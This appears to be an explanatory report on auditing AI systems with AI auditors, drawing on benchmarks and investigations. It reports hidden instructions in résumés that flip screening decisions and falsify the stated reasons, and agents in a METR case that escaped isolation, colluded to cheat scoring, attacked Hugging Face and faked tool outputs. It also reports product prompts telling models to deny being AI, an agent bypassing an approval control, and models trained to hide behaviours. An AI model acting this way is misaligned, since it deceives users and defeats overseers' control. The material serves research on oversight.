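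Differences in source material don't explain the gap, and for some companies they should have narrowed it. Seven companies, including Google, wrote their own reports for the Index and could include information they had never published. All 13 companies could then respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the final scores by an average of 9.71 points. The Index team wrote xAI's report from public information, much as the Atlas pipeline would.

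Those 9.71 points show how much a first reading can miss. An AI auditor should therefore send its draft findings to the audited organisation before finalising them. But companies have little reason to point out scores that are too high, so the auditor should recheck some of the high scores itself.

The standard for "adequate" also changes. Earlier editions of the Index gave a point for describing a language model as capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained for. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline in transparency. Some companies did stop disclosing some information, but only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, so part of the fall may come from stricter criteria.

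### An AI agent as a second searcher

Wan and colleagues used an AI agent only to gather information. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the agent, based on Anthropic's Claude 4, searched the same kinds of sources as the human team.

On average, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 indicators per company, and found information they had missed on 13. It was good at finding details scattered across many pages, such as usage policies. It was worse at answering questions about data and computing, which the researchers think require reading a few long documents closely.

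The human team's mistakes were mostly things it overlooked. The agent overlooked things too, but it also returned passages that looked relevant and weren't. Telling the difference often took an expert, so the human team reviewed everything the agent found. For a bank, this suggests using an agent as a second searcher and having a person check each passage before using it to support a finding.

### Judging a technical file against the EU AI Act

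A legal assessment is harder than a disclosure score because the auditor has to decide whether what the document describes would satisfy the law. The EU AI Act requires such an assessment for high-risk systems, including many credit-scoring systems. Estimates of the work reach two and a half days and €7,500 per system, which makes it tempting to use a language model instead.

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested how well that works. They first released the benchmark in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Companies rarely publish their technical files, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini invent 120 excerpts in three steps:

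1. It described fictional systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and exam proctoring.
2. For each system and one article of the Act, it wrote a plan for whether and how the system should breach that article.
3. It wrote an excerpt of technical documentation to match the plan.

The articles were 9 (risk management), 10 (data governance), 12 (record-keeping), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards breaches.

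Six legal experts, ranging from law students to qualified lawyers, then rated the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three experts rating each excerpt. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which the researchers consider too low for strong conclusions. One expert was much harsher than the others and another much more lenient. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept their ratings to avoid discarding data after seeing the results.

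The experts disagreed most over risk management in a credit-scoring system, which they rated 1, 5 and 5. The reference answer for each excerpt is the median, so a model that answered 5 here would count as exactly right, even though one expert thought the system very probably broke the law.

Ten language models did the same task. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Agreement with the expert median (weighted kappa) | Average difference from the median, in points |
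|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.19 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model is better than a lawyer, because a median, like the average privacy rating in the Munich study, is easier to match than one person's rating.

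OpenAI's o3 mini, the weakest model, rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the expert median and only 1.7% below it. It would therefore tend to pass systems that experts would question, which is the kind of mistake that matters most in an audit.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient but did worse on the other three measures, which were agreement, ranking and average error. It probably marked down sound excerpts along with the bad ones.

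Although o3 mini's ratings were too high, it ranked the excerpts about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 did (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.78), so correcting its ratings might work better. An auditor could measure how far such a model's ratings are from experts' ratings on some excerpts, then adjust its other ratings accordingly.

### What invented excerpts leave out

The experts found the invented excerpts plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5. But GPT-4.1-mini usually had instructions to include a flaw, so a careful reader can normally find it in the text. In a real technical file, the worst problem may be a test that the company left out, or a description of a procedure that nobody follows. The invented excerpts don't describe a real system, so the benchmark can't measure whether a model would notice an untrue statement.

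Each excerpt also covers only one article, although the articles' requirements depend on one another. A bank may promise under Article 14 that staff will investigate suspicious decisions, but describe a log under Article 12 that records too little for them to do so. An auditor that reads one article at a time could pass both. In real assessments, lawyers, engineers and regulators also question one another, whereas the models had one attempt with a fixed set of materials.

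Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documentation to get a high rating from the model that assesses it. An excerpt that repeats the wording of Article 14 might get a better rating than a plain description of a better procedure. To check for this, an auditor could have the same facts rewritten in plainer language and see whether the rating changes.

The law is also changing. The benchmark reflects the Act as of September 2025, when there were no court rulings and the technical standards weren't finished. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, so every finding should state which version of the law the auditor applied.

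### Knowing the law isn't the same as applying it

The models in that benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones answer questions about the Act well. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, November 2026) reports a contest in which five purpose-built assistants and three general-purpose systems answered 110 open-ended questions about the Act. A model judge, GPT-5.4, checked each answer against a list of required points.

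In the harder version, the question came at the end of a long conversation, and a simulated user then suggested that the answer might be wrong. The table shows the share of questions where an answer met every point.

| System | Plain question | Long conversation and pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with excerpts from a document search | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% |
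| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Weakest entrant (anonymous) | 62.7% | 61.8% |

Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI were the only entrants to beat all three general-purpose systems overall, but the overall score counts brevity, speed, tone and citations as well as correctness. The top four do not clearly differ on correctness, since the margin of error with 110 questions is about 6 points. A bank shouldn't assume that a product sold for compliance work answers legal questions more accurately than a general model with a good search tool.

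Citations were less precise than answers for most systems. GPT-5.5 with document search cited 98.5% of the expected articles on plain questions, but only 90.5% when the paragraph also had to be right. If a finding cites the wrong paragraph, the bank will have more trouble acting on it and can dispute it more easily.

One person reviewed 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them. This suggests that the judge is reliable, but not necessarily that the answer key is correct. The most commonly failed question asked whether a system that only organises information for a listed high-risk use is itself high-risk. The key required a clear no, and the judge marked the answer wrong in 45 of 48 judgments, typically because it said "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, but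 not if the system profiles people, so "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer.

The contest tests knowledge of the law. An assistant could recite all of Article 14 and still be unable to tell whether anyone at the bank reviews the screener's decisions.

### Do the stated reasons match the decision?

The document that matters to a rejected applicant is the letter explaining the rejection. An auditor can check whether the reasons in the letter support the decision, whether they fit the facts in the application, and whether they actually caused the rejection. The first two checks require only the application and the letter.

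Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested the first two on language models that screen résumés. Each model assessed a résumé normally, then again with an instruction it should have ignored, such as an unauthorised request to waive a requirement, or a line hidden in the résumé telling it to shortlist the candidate. The researchers looked at 2,191 pairs of assessments in which the normal decision went against what the attacker wanted.

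| Result of the attack | Pairs | New problem in the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Decision reversed | 93 | 93 (100%) |
| Decision unchanged | 2,098 | 8 (0.4%) |

In one example, a successful attack changed the model's decision from "reject" to "shortlist" and its assessment of the qualifications from "not met" to "met". A recruiter who read only the final record would see a qualified candidate and no sign of interference.

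The 100% figure is less surprising given that the candidate's qualifications hadn't changed. Hardly any honest reason could support the opposite decision, except an admission that the model had followed an improper instruction. It helps auditors to compare the stated reasons with the original application, because the reasons can be consistent with the decision even when both are wrong.

The low rate of problems in the unchanged decisions doesn't prove that the explanations were honest either. Roy and colleagues point out that consistency doesn't reveal a model's internal reasoning. The loan screener's reasons could fit both the decision and the application but omit the sentence about religion that had decided the outcome.

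An auditor needs a paired test to find out what affected the outcome. If the letter gives a high debt-to-income ratio as the reason for denial, the auditor can resubmit the application with only that ratio lowered. If the application is still denied, that suggests the ratio wasn't the deciding factor, though the applicant may also have failed on something else.

The hiring audit shows why this is worth doing, because in one setup a résumé could be shortlisted without qualifications that were labelled as required. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and one model, MiniMax-M3, still shortlisted it every time, although its average score for the résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100.

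### Instructions that users never see

Most AI products use a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer writes and the user doesn't see. It can reveal things that no public document would, such as an instruction to hide something from the user.

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products for instructions that protect users or work against them. The audit covered eight subjects, including honesty about being an AI, privacy, manipulation and fairness. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed relevant passages from each prompt, then six trained annotators rejected weak proposals and added passages the model had missed. Three experts reviewed the results, and an instruction counted as problematic only if all three agreed.

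There were 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, and a passage could get a label on more than one subject. Of the 88 products, 34 (38.6%) had at least one problematic label. One prompt contained the line "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another instructed the model to work users' personal information into its answers without explaining where it came from. Only 21 products had protective instructions on all eight subjects.

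This division of work suits the task because people check every proposal, so the model can safely propose too much. The unanimity rule makes it unlikely that a product gets a bad mark by mistake, and it also makes 38.6% a cautious figure for these prompts. The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including instructions never to suggest ending a conversation.

The counts of protective instructions are harder to interpret. Average prompt length more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, and longer prompts have room for more instructions of every kind. A missing instruction may not matter if the developer has already trained the model to behave that way, and a model may ignore instructions it is given. Anthropic's products had the most protective instructions, an average of 62.3, but an Anthropic model proposed the passages. The human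 checks reduce the risk of bias towards Anthropic's products, but repeating that step with another company's model would have tested for it.

The prompts also came from public collections of leaked and disclosed prompts, so they may be out of date or incomplete. Lin and colleagues found a second copy of the same product's prompt in another collection for 50 of the 88, and for 22 of those the best match overlapped by more than 70%. Products that guard their prompts well are probably underrepresented.

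A bank's auditor wouldn't have these problems, because the bank can hand over the current prompt and its earlier versions. Suppose the screener's prompt includes the line "Do not mention the applicant's postcode in the reasons." The bank might have added the line to keep letters short, or to hide from applicants that postcodes affect decisions. Either way, the auditor has a reason to test whether they do.

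### Working through one claim of human oversight

Suppose the bank's technical file contains this passage: "A trained loan officer reviews each application that the screener recommends for rejection. The officer can override the recommendation at any time."

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. Among other things, they must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override it and stop it. An AI auditor could compare the passage with those requirements as follows.

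| Point | What the text supports | What the auditor would have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The bank has a review step for rejections, but mentions none for approvals | Whether an officer reviewed each rejection before the bank sent the letter |
| Understanding | The officers have had some training | Whether they can describe the screener's known weaknesses |
| Override | The bank permits it | Whether the software allows it, how often officers do it, and whether it counts against them |
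| Over-reliance | Nothing | Whether officers notice when a recommendation is clearly wrong |
| Stopping the system | Nothing | Whether anyone has the authority and the means to do it, ideally in a drill |

The auditor can use arithmetic to check whether the claim is realistic. If the screener recommends 400 rejections a day and the bank has two officers who each spend seven hours on reviews, they have 840 minutes for 400 applications, or about two minutes each. That might be enough time to confirm that a document is missing, but not to reconsider a difficult case. The auditor can get the number of rejections and the officers' review hours from the bank without testing the screener.

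The override rate is harder to interpret. If officers overrode none of the last 8,000 recommendations, the screener may be very accurate, or the officers may be confirming its recommendations without checking them. To find out which, the auditor could add 50 invented applications to the officers' queue, each from a clearly creditworthy applicant whom the screener recommends rejecting. If the officers catch 45 of these errors, they are doing a real review, but if they catch only 5, their review provides very little oversight.

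From the passage alone, the auditor could report that the bank describes a review step that would meet part of Article 14, that the file contains nothing about over-reliance or stopping the system, and that nobody has yet tested whether the reviews take place. It shouldn't report that the screener has effective human oversight, however well the passage is written.

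## Tracing who is answerable from an AI system's records

A bank may state in its technical file that a loan officer reviews every rejection, but only the records of particular rejections can show whether an officer did so and, if nobody did, who has to explain why.

Accountability is a relation between people in which one person owes a duty and another is entitled to ask how they carried it out. Records give both of them the same facts to argue about. An AI auditor can test whether the records connect an action to a duty and to a person, but it can't declare that person to blame, because the authority to do so comes from a contract, a regulator or a court, and the accused person has a right to reply. Diakopoulos similarly says that audits in general don't guarantee accountability, but produce information that others have to understand and use.

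Causing harm is also different from being responsible for it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for investigating accidents involving several AI agents, and it borrows four separate findings from negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm. A loan officer who skips a required review has breached a duty, even if a careful review would have led to the same rejection. A report that named a single culprit couldn't show that the officer breached a duty without causing the rejection. Du and Chen intend the system's output to inform human and legal judgment, which seems the right role for any AI auditor's finding about responsibility.

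### Five things the records must support

Nian and colleagues list five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

| Dimension | The AI auditor's question | A record that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the system do? | Each tool call, with its full inputs and its result |
| Lifecycle coverage | What else happened along the way? | Blocked attempts, retries, approvals and hand-offs between agents |
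| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The rule in force at the time, and every fact the rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the person who made the request, through each agent and tool, to the service that acted |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust this record? | Signatures that a third party can verify |

A log can look complete but lack details an auditor needs. If it shows that an agent queried a customer database but omits the query and the data returned, the auditor can't reconstruct what happened. A log may also show that an agent sent an email with a manager's approval, but omit that a policy check had blocked an earlier version. The auditor then can't tell whether the email was routine or a successful attempt to get around the policy.

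For policy checkability, Nian and colleagues allow three results: the action complied with the rule, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell, which they call "undecidable". If a rule requires prior approval and the log has no field for approvals, compliance can't be checked however many events are logged. The other four dimensions depend on evidence integrity, because even a complete record is useless if someone fabricated it.

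Keeping such records seems practical. The team's own tool intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run and records each call's inputs, output, time and policy decision. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But it only partly helped to trace who was responsible, because it captured the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of requests that led to the call.

Reconstructing that chain afterwards is much harder. The team also tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote what. When they removed all the agents' names, the method attributed 22% to 24% of the output to the right agent, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. An agency would do far better to log the names from the start.

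Nian and colleagues haven't demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system, and their evidence comes from tools they built. Their framework covers only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires approval", so it doesn't cover whether an agent treated a customer considerately.

### A wrongly cancelled benefit

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to handle customer messages. Rosa, who gets help with her rent, writes to say she has moved. The agent cancels her benefit, and she finds out when her rent goes unpaid. The agency's AI auditor finds five records.

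| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | Rosa's message at 9:02: "I've moved to 14 Mill Road. Please update my address." |
| Permission | The rules in force that day. The agent may change an address by itself, but may cancel a benefit only after a caseworker approves the cancellation |
| Approval | At 9:03 a caseworker, Tom, clicked "approve" on a screen headed "Change of address", four seconds after opening it |
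| Tool call | At 9:04 the agent ran the "cancel benefit" command on Rosa's account, giving the reason "left property". The command succeeded |
| Owner | The agency's register lists the head of claims as responsible for the agent's permissions and the approval screen |

If the records are genuine, they support a fairly full account. Rosa asked for a change of address, but the agent ran the wrong command. The cancellation broke the agency's rule because Tom had approved something else. Tom spent only four seconds on the approval screen, but reading it more slowly would not have revealed the cancellation. The head of claims has to explain why approval for one action allowed the agent to take another.

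The auditor should stop there. The head of claims may have asked for a better screen in January and been refused the money. None of the five records would show that, so someone has to ask whether it happened.

Now remove the approval record. The auditor can still conclude that the agent cancelled a benefit without a request from Rosa, that the cancellation needed approval, and that the head of claims was responsible for the approval process. It can no longer conclude that the cancellation broke the approval rule. There are at least three possibilities:

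- Nobody approved anything, and the agent got past the control. The head of claims has to explain how.
- Tom saw a screen headed "Cancel benefit" and approved it. Tom has to explain why.
- Tom saw only a change of address, as in the original account.

The correct finding on this rule is "undecidable". An AI auditor could easily report "no approval" instead, because a log that omits an approval someone gave looks the same as a log of an action nobody approved. The agency could prevent this confusion by recording when each approval step starts and ends, whatever the outcome. If the agency had a duty to keep approval records, the gap is also evidence of a breach.

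### Causing an error and failing to catch it

Even with all five records, Tom is the easiest person to blame because he was the last to touch the case. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which human operators absorb the liability for failures they couldn't have prevented. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a test for automated checkers that also works for people: a checker is responsible for missing an error only if it could have caught the error and had the job of catching it.

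Du and Chen's method keeps these questions apart. It gives each participant a degree of causal responsibility:

degree = 1 / (number of actions that must change together + number of other facts that must be held fixed)

If the agent had run the right command, Rosa would have kept her benefit. That one change is enough to alter the outcome, so the agent's degree of responsibility is 1. If the software would have stopped the cancellation without Tom's click, his degree is also 1. These degrees needn't add up to 1 because they aren't shares of the blame. If two agents had each sent a cancellation, stopping only one would have made no difference. Both actions would have to change, so each agent's degree would be 1/2.

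Tom's degree of 1 doesn't make him culpable, because the method also requires a breach of duty, and he approved only what the screen showed him.

The calculation assumes that everyone influenced one another only through recorded messages. If Tom's manager had told him in the corridor to clear his queue by ten o'clock, the method would miss that instruction. The method also tests whether an action was a cause by running the system again with that action changed. This gives an exact answer only if the agency can reproduce the original run, which is often impossible with a model that another company hosts.

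Records are harder to assemble when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that an organisation controls the whole system only while it governs every agent in it. If Rosa's landlord had used an agent to report the move, the benefits agency might need the landlord's logs to find out what that agent had been told, but might have no right to them.

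### How often models blame the right component

Rosa's case involves one agent and a few events. When several agents pass work to one another, it can be hard to find where a failure began. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, from 184 failed runs. In each run, they looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

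The language models in that study named the right agent in at most 53.5% of cases and found the right step in at most 14.2%. Later work has improved on both figures. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that follows the dependencies between steps instead of just reading the log. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models with ordinary prompts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built another benchmark from 220 failures, with much fuller records.

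| Study | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | All of Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT*, best configuration | Algorithm-generated systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| | Hand-crafted systems | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Algorithm-generated systems (about 9 steps) | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| | Hand-crafted systems (about 29 steps) | 82.1% | 35.7% |
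| Chen and colleagues, average for an agent with full records | Three agent systems | 65.9% | 30.3% |

The studies use different data and give the model different information, so small gaps between rows mean little. Zheng and colleagues' scores for the longer runs are all consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, in which each run would count for 3.6 percentage points. The older Claude Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39.3% of the longer runs, which would be one run more than Opus 5.

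Identifying the right step matters for accountability even when the right agent has been found. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60% of the longer runs but the right step in only 7%. It often named the right agent for the wrong reason. An agency that acted on such a finding might replace the right component but leave the fault in place, or accuse someone of a mistake they didn't make.

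Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of missing records. Their AI investigator found the right step 30% of the time with complete records, but only 19% without the instructions and messages that each agent had received. Its accuracy at naming the agent fell from 66% to 56%. Letting it rerun the system to test its hypotheses raised step accuracy to 33%. The agency should therefore keep records of what its agent read, as well as of the agent's actions.

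A model can answer poorly even when its internal activations contain the relevant information. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small open model, Qwen 7B. The classifier found the right step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. Such a classifier could help an auditor with access to its own model's internals, but this one learned from labelled failures in the same benchmark and may do worse on an agency's logs.

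### When experts disagree about the cause

These accuracy figures assume that each failure has one correct explanation, but the benchmarks define that explanation differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the failure began with the invented fact. Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed. Each answer depends on a view about the agents' duties, which an auditor can't get from the log alone.

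In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 runs. They disagreed about which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. Sometimes they had different ideas of what the agents should have done, such as whether to search the web or write code first. The researchers argue that models score low largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered much of the range of expert opinion.

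That is a good reason not to assume that Claude Opus 5 was simply wrong in the 64% of longer runs where it didn't pick the labelled step. But matching one of several accepted answers is also easier than matching a single one. An engineer can use a list of plausible causes by fixing all of them, but the list is much less useful to a manager deciding whether Tom did something wrong, unless it also states which duty each explanation assumes.

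### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is probably the largest public example of models reading another AI system's records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They worked together on ways to cheat the benchmark's scoring, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

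Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of model access, which OpenAI provided free, and METR took no payment.

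The investigation recovered long chains of delegation. One agent had coordinated much of the cheating by assigning tasks to other agents, which passed them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to that first agent.

METR gives three warnings about its analysis agents:

- **Errors.** One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.
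- **Borrowed viewpoints.** GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, without questioning it. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.
- **Possible deception.** The investigators saw no specific case of their agents lying, but weren't confident that they would have caught it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

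The malicious code episode shows how an AI auditor can misjudge responsibility by adopting the viewpoint of the agents it is reviewing. The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, and it replied that the first account might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board. Those agents had no authority to approve anything. An AI auditor would make the same mistake in Rosa's case if it treated a message from another agent as a caseworker's consent.

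### What people checked by hand

The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with passages from many transcripts. Analysis agents had selected most of those passages, so reading them could expose a false description but was unlikely to reveal anything the agents had missed. The investigators also read some passages chosen at random and others that OpenAI's researchers pointed out.

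Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so the team estimated the times from clues such as clock readings. They checked the estimates against the true times of 20 actions, which OpenAI supplied. Times taken directly from clues were accurate to within seconds, and times estimated between clues were accurate to within a few minutes.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, the team took 100 random messages and had an analysis agent look for the action that had sent each one. The agent found it for 93. This is good evidence that little was missing, but it depends on the agent having searched accurately.

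Other parts got little human attention. The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from at least three of those searches.

The transcripts were not fully reliable, because at least 96 of them, or about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but an early search for deception had missed them, and better fakes would be harder to find.

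METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. It also says such an investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available.

The report describes in detail which agents did what, but it doesn't establish which people should have prevented the attack. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's plans to fix the problem. Identifying the people responsible would have required records about people's decisions and permission to examine them, which a better analysis model wouldn't have provided.

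### Who answers for the AI auditor

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, draw on METR's experience to argue that using models to oversee other models seems unavoidable, because agents already produce far more text than people can read. From their tests on labelled transcripts, they conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but don't yet look feasible where it is important to catch nearly every case.

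However, an AI auditor could add another actor that nobody answers for. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* describes the general problem in systems of agents. A coordinating agent has nominal authority but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while a sub-agent controls the work but lacks the wider context, and neither is clearly responsible. METR's analysis agents had a similar structure, with layers of sub-agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that humans control decisions about causes, since these affect what happens next.

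The METR case partly supports both sides. Three named people took responsibility for the report and disclosed its weaknesses. But they had to rely on analysis they couldn't fully check, and a person's signature provides less assurance when they have seen only material the model selected.

Part of the remedy is to hold the AI auditor to the standards it applies to others. The agency should keep the auditor's instructions, a list of the records it opened, and the exact passages behind each finding. A reviewer can then retrace a finding and sample records that the auditor skipped. A named employee should be responsible for how the agency uses the auditor.

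How much a person needs to read depends on how the finding will be used. An estimate that about 700 agents joined an attack is still useful if a few transcripts were misread, but a finding that Tom approved a cancellation is unreliable if even one approval was misread. His case has only five records, and someone at the agency should read all of them and hear from Tom before deciding whether he did anything wrong.

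## Measuring how often an AI auditor is right

A person can read the five records in Rosa's case and check the AI auditor's finding directly. The bank can't do that for 100,000 loan records, so it has to test the auditor on cases with known answers and use the results to decide how far to trust it on the rest.

A test of an AI auditor should produce two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. An auditor that flags 80 of 100 violations and 20 of 400 sound cases has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Neither number is much use alone, because an auditor can get a perfect detection rate by flagging everything and a perfect false-alarm rate by flagging nothing.

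### Expert labels and planted flaws

The known answers, called reference answers, come either from experts who label real cases or from someone who plants flaws on purpose.

Expert labels can show how often the auditor agrees with experts on the kind of cases it will handle in practice, but not whether the experts are right. If the experts overlook postcodes that stand in for ethnicity, an auditor that overlooks them too will be marked correct.

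A planted flaw is known to exist, so an auditor that doesn't report it has made a mistake. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. They are also a poor test of false alarms, because the system may have natural flaws too, and a correct report of one would be counted as a false alarm.

Reference answers can flag harmless behaviour or miss real violations, so an auditor can be marked wrong for a correct judgment. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes tests of an AI detector called Jev, some of them on a privacy benchmark that lists the secrets an AI agent should keep in each case. In one case, the agent told a neighbour how much a fundraiser had raised. The benchmark counted this as a violation because the total was on the list, although it wasn't sensitive in context. In another, the agent gave patients' surgery details to an outside charity, but the reference answer was "no violation"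 because those details weren't on the list.

The bank could reasonably use both methods, planting biases of a realistic size in a copy of the screener and having experts label a random sample of real records.

### When the experts disagree

Researchers often treat the median of several experts' ratings as the right answer, as AIReg-Bench did with legal experts. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined the disagreement this hides in three software tasks. In one task, six people rated programmers' descriptions of their code changes on a five-point scale. The highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart for nearly half of the descriptions.

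A median is easier to match than one person's rating, so He and colleagues compared human raters, like the models, against a median. They removed one human rater at a time and measured how well that person agreed with the median of the others. By that standard, the best model judge from each of the three original studies did worse overall than a typical human rater. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

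On the most disputed items, the models sometimes seemed to beat people, partly because of how the researchers select those items. If three people rate something 1, 3 and 5, it counts as disputed because those people disagree, so they are bound to look bad on it. A rater who played no part in the selection doesn't have that handicap. When He and colleagues put a human in the model's place on disputed code summaries, the human gained the same apparent advantage.

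Close agreement with the median therefore shows that an auditor's ratings are near the middle of expert opinion, but not that the middle is correct or that the auditor is as good as one of the experts.

The rating form can also cause some of the disagreement. A reviewer might find "breach" and "not a breach" equally defensible for the disclosure of Maya's appointment, but a yes-or-no form makes them pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They tested five commercial models at rating toxic comments. The usual method of choosing a judge picked one that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several right answers.

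It also helps to know whether an auditor tends to be too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges assessed whether 50 medical answers expressed the right amount of uncertainty. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, so combining their votes didn't correct the leniency. A bank that wants to catch violations should compare its auditor with its strictest competent expert as well as with the median expert.

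### What Cohen's kappa measures

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. Chance agreement is how often they would match if each kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge and human raters agreed on 86.7% of labels, for a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of people agreed on 88.9%, for a kappa of 0.76.

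Kappa can be misleading when violations are rare. The table shows results for one auditor, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, on two sets of 10,000 records.

| | Half are violations | 1% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 4,000 of 5,000 | 80 of 100 |
| Sound records flagged | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Observed agreement with the reference answers | 87.5% | 94.9% |
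| Chance agreement | 50.0% | 93.4% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The auditor is equally good in both columns, but its kappa falls by more than two-thirds. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, gives a real example. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human raters on one kind of violation involving files. On two rare kinds, its kappa was slightly below zero, although it and the human raters agreed on most cases.

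For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends judging a model by its detection and false-alarm rates when the right answers are known. Those rates don't automatically change with the share of violations. Kappa is more useful for comparing two experts when neither expert's answers are treated as the standard, and a report should give the raw agreement beside it.

### AuditBench

The best evidence on planted flaws comes from *AuditBench*, which tests whether an AI agent can find a flaw that a model has been trained to hide. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing, which produced 56 models.

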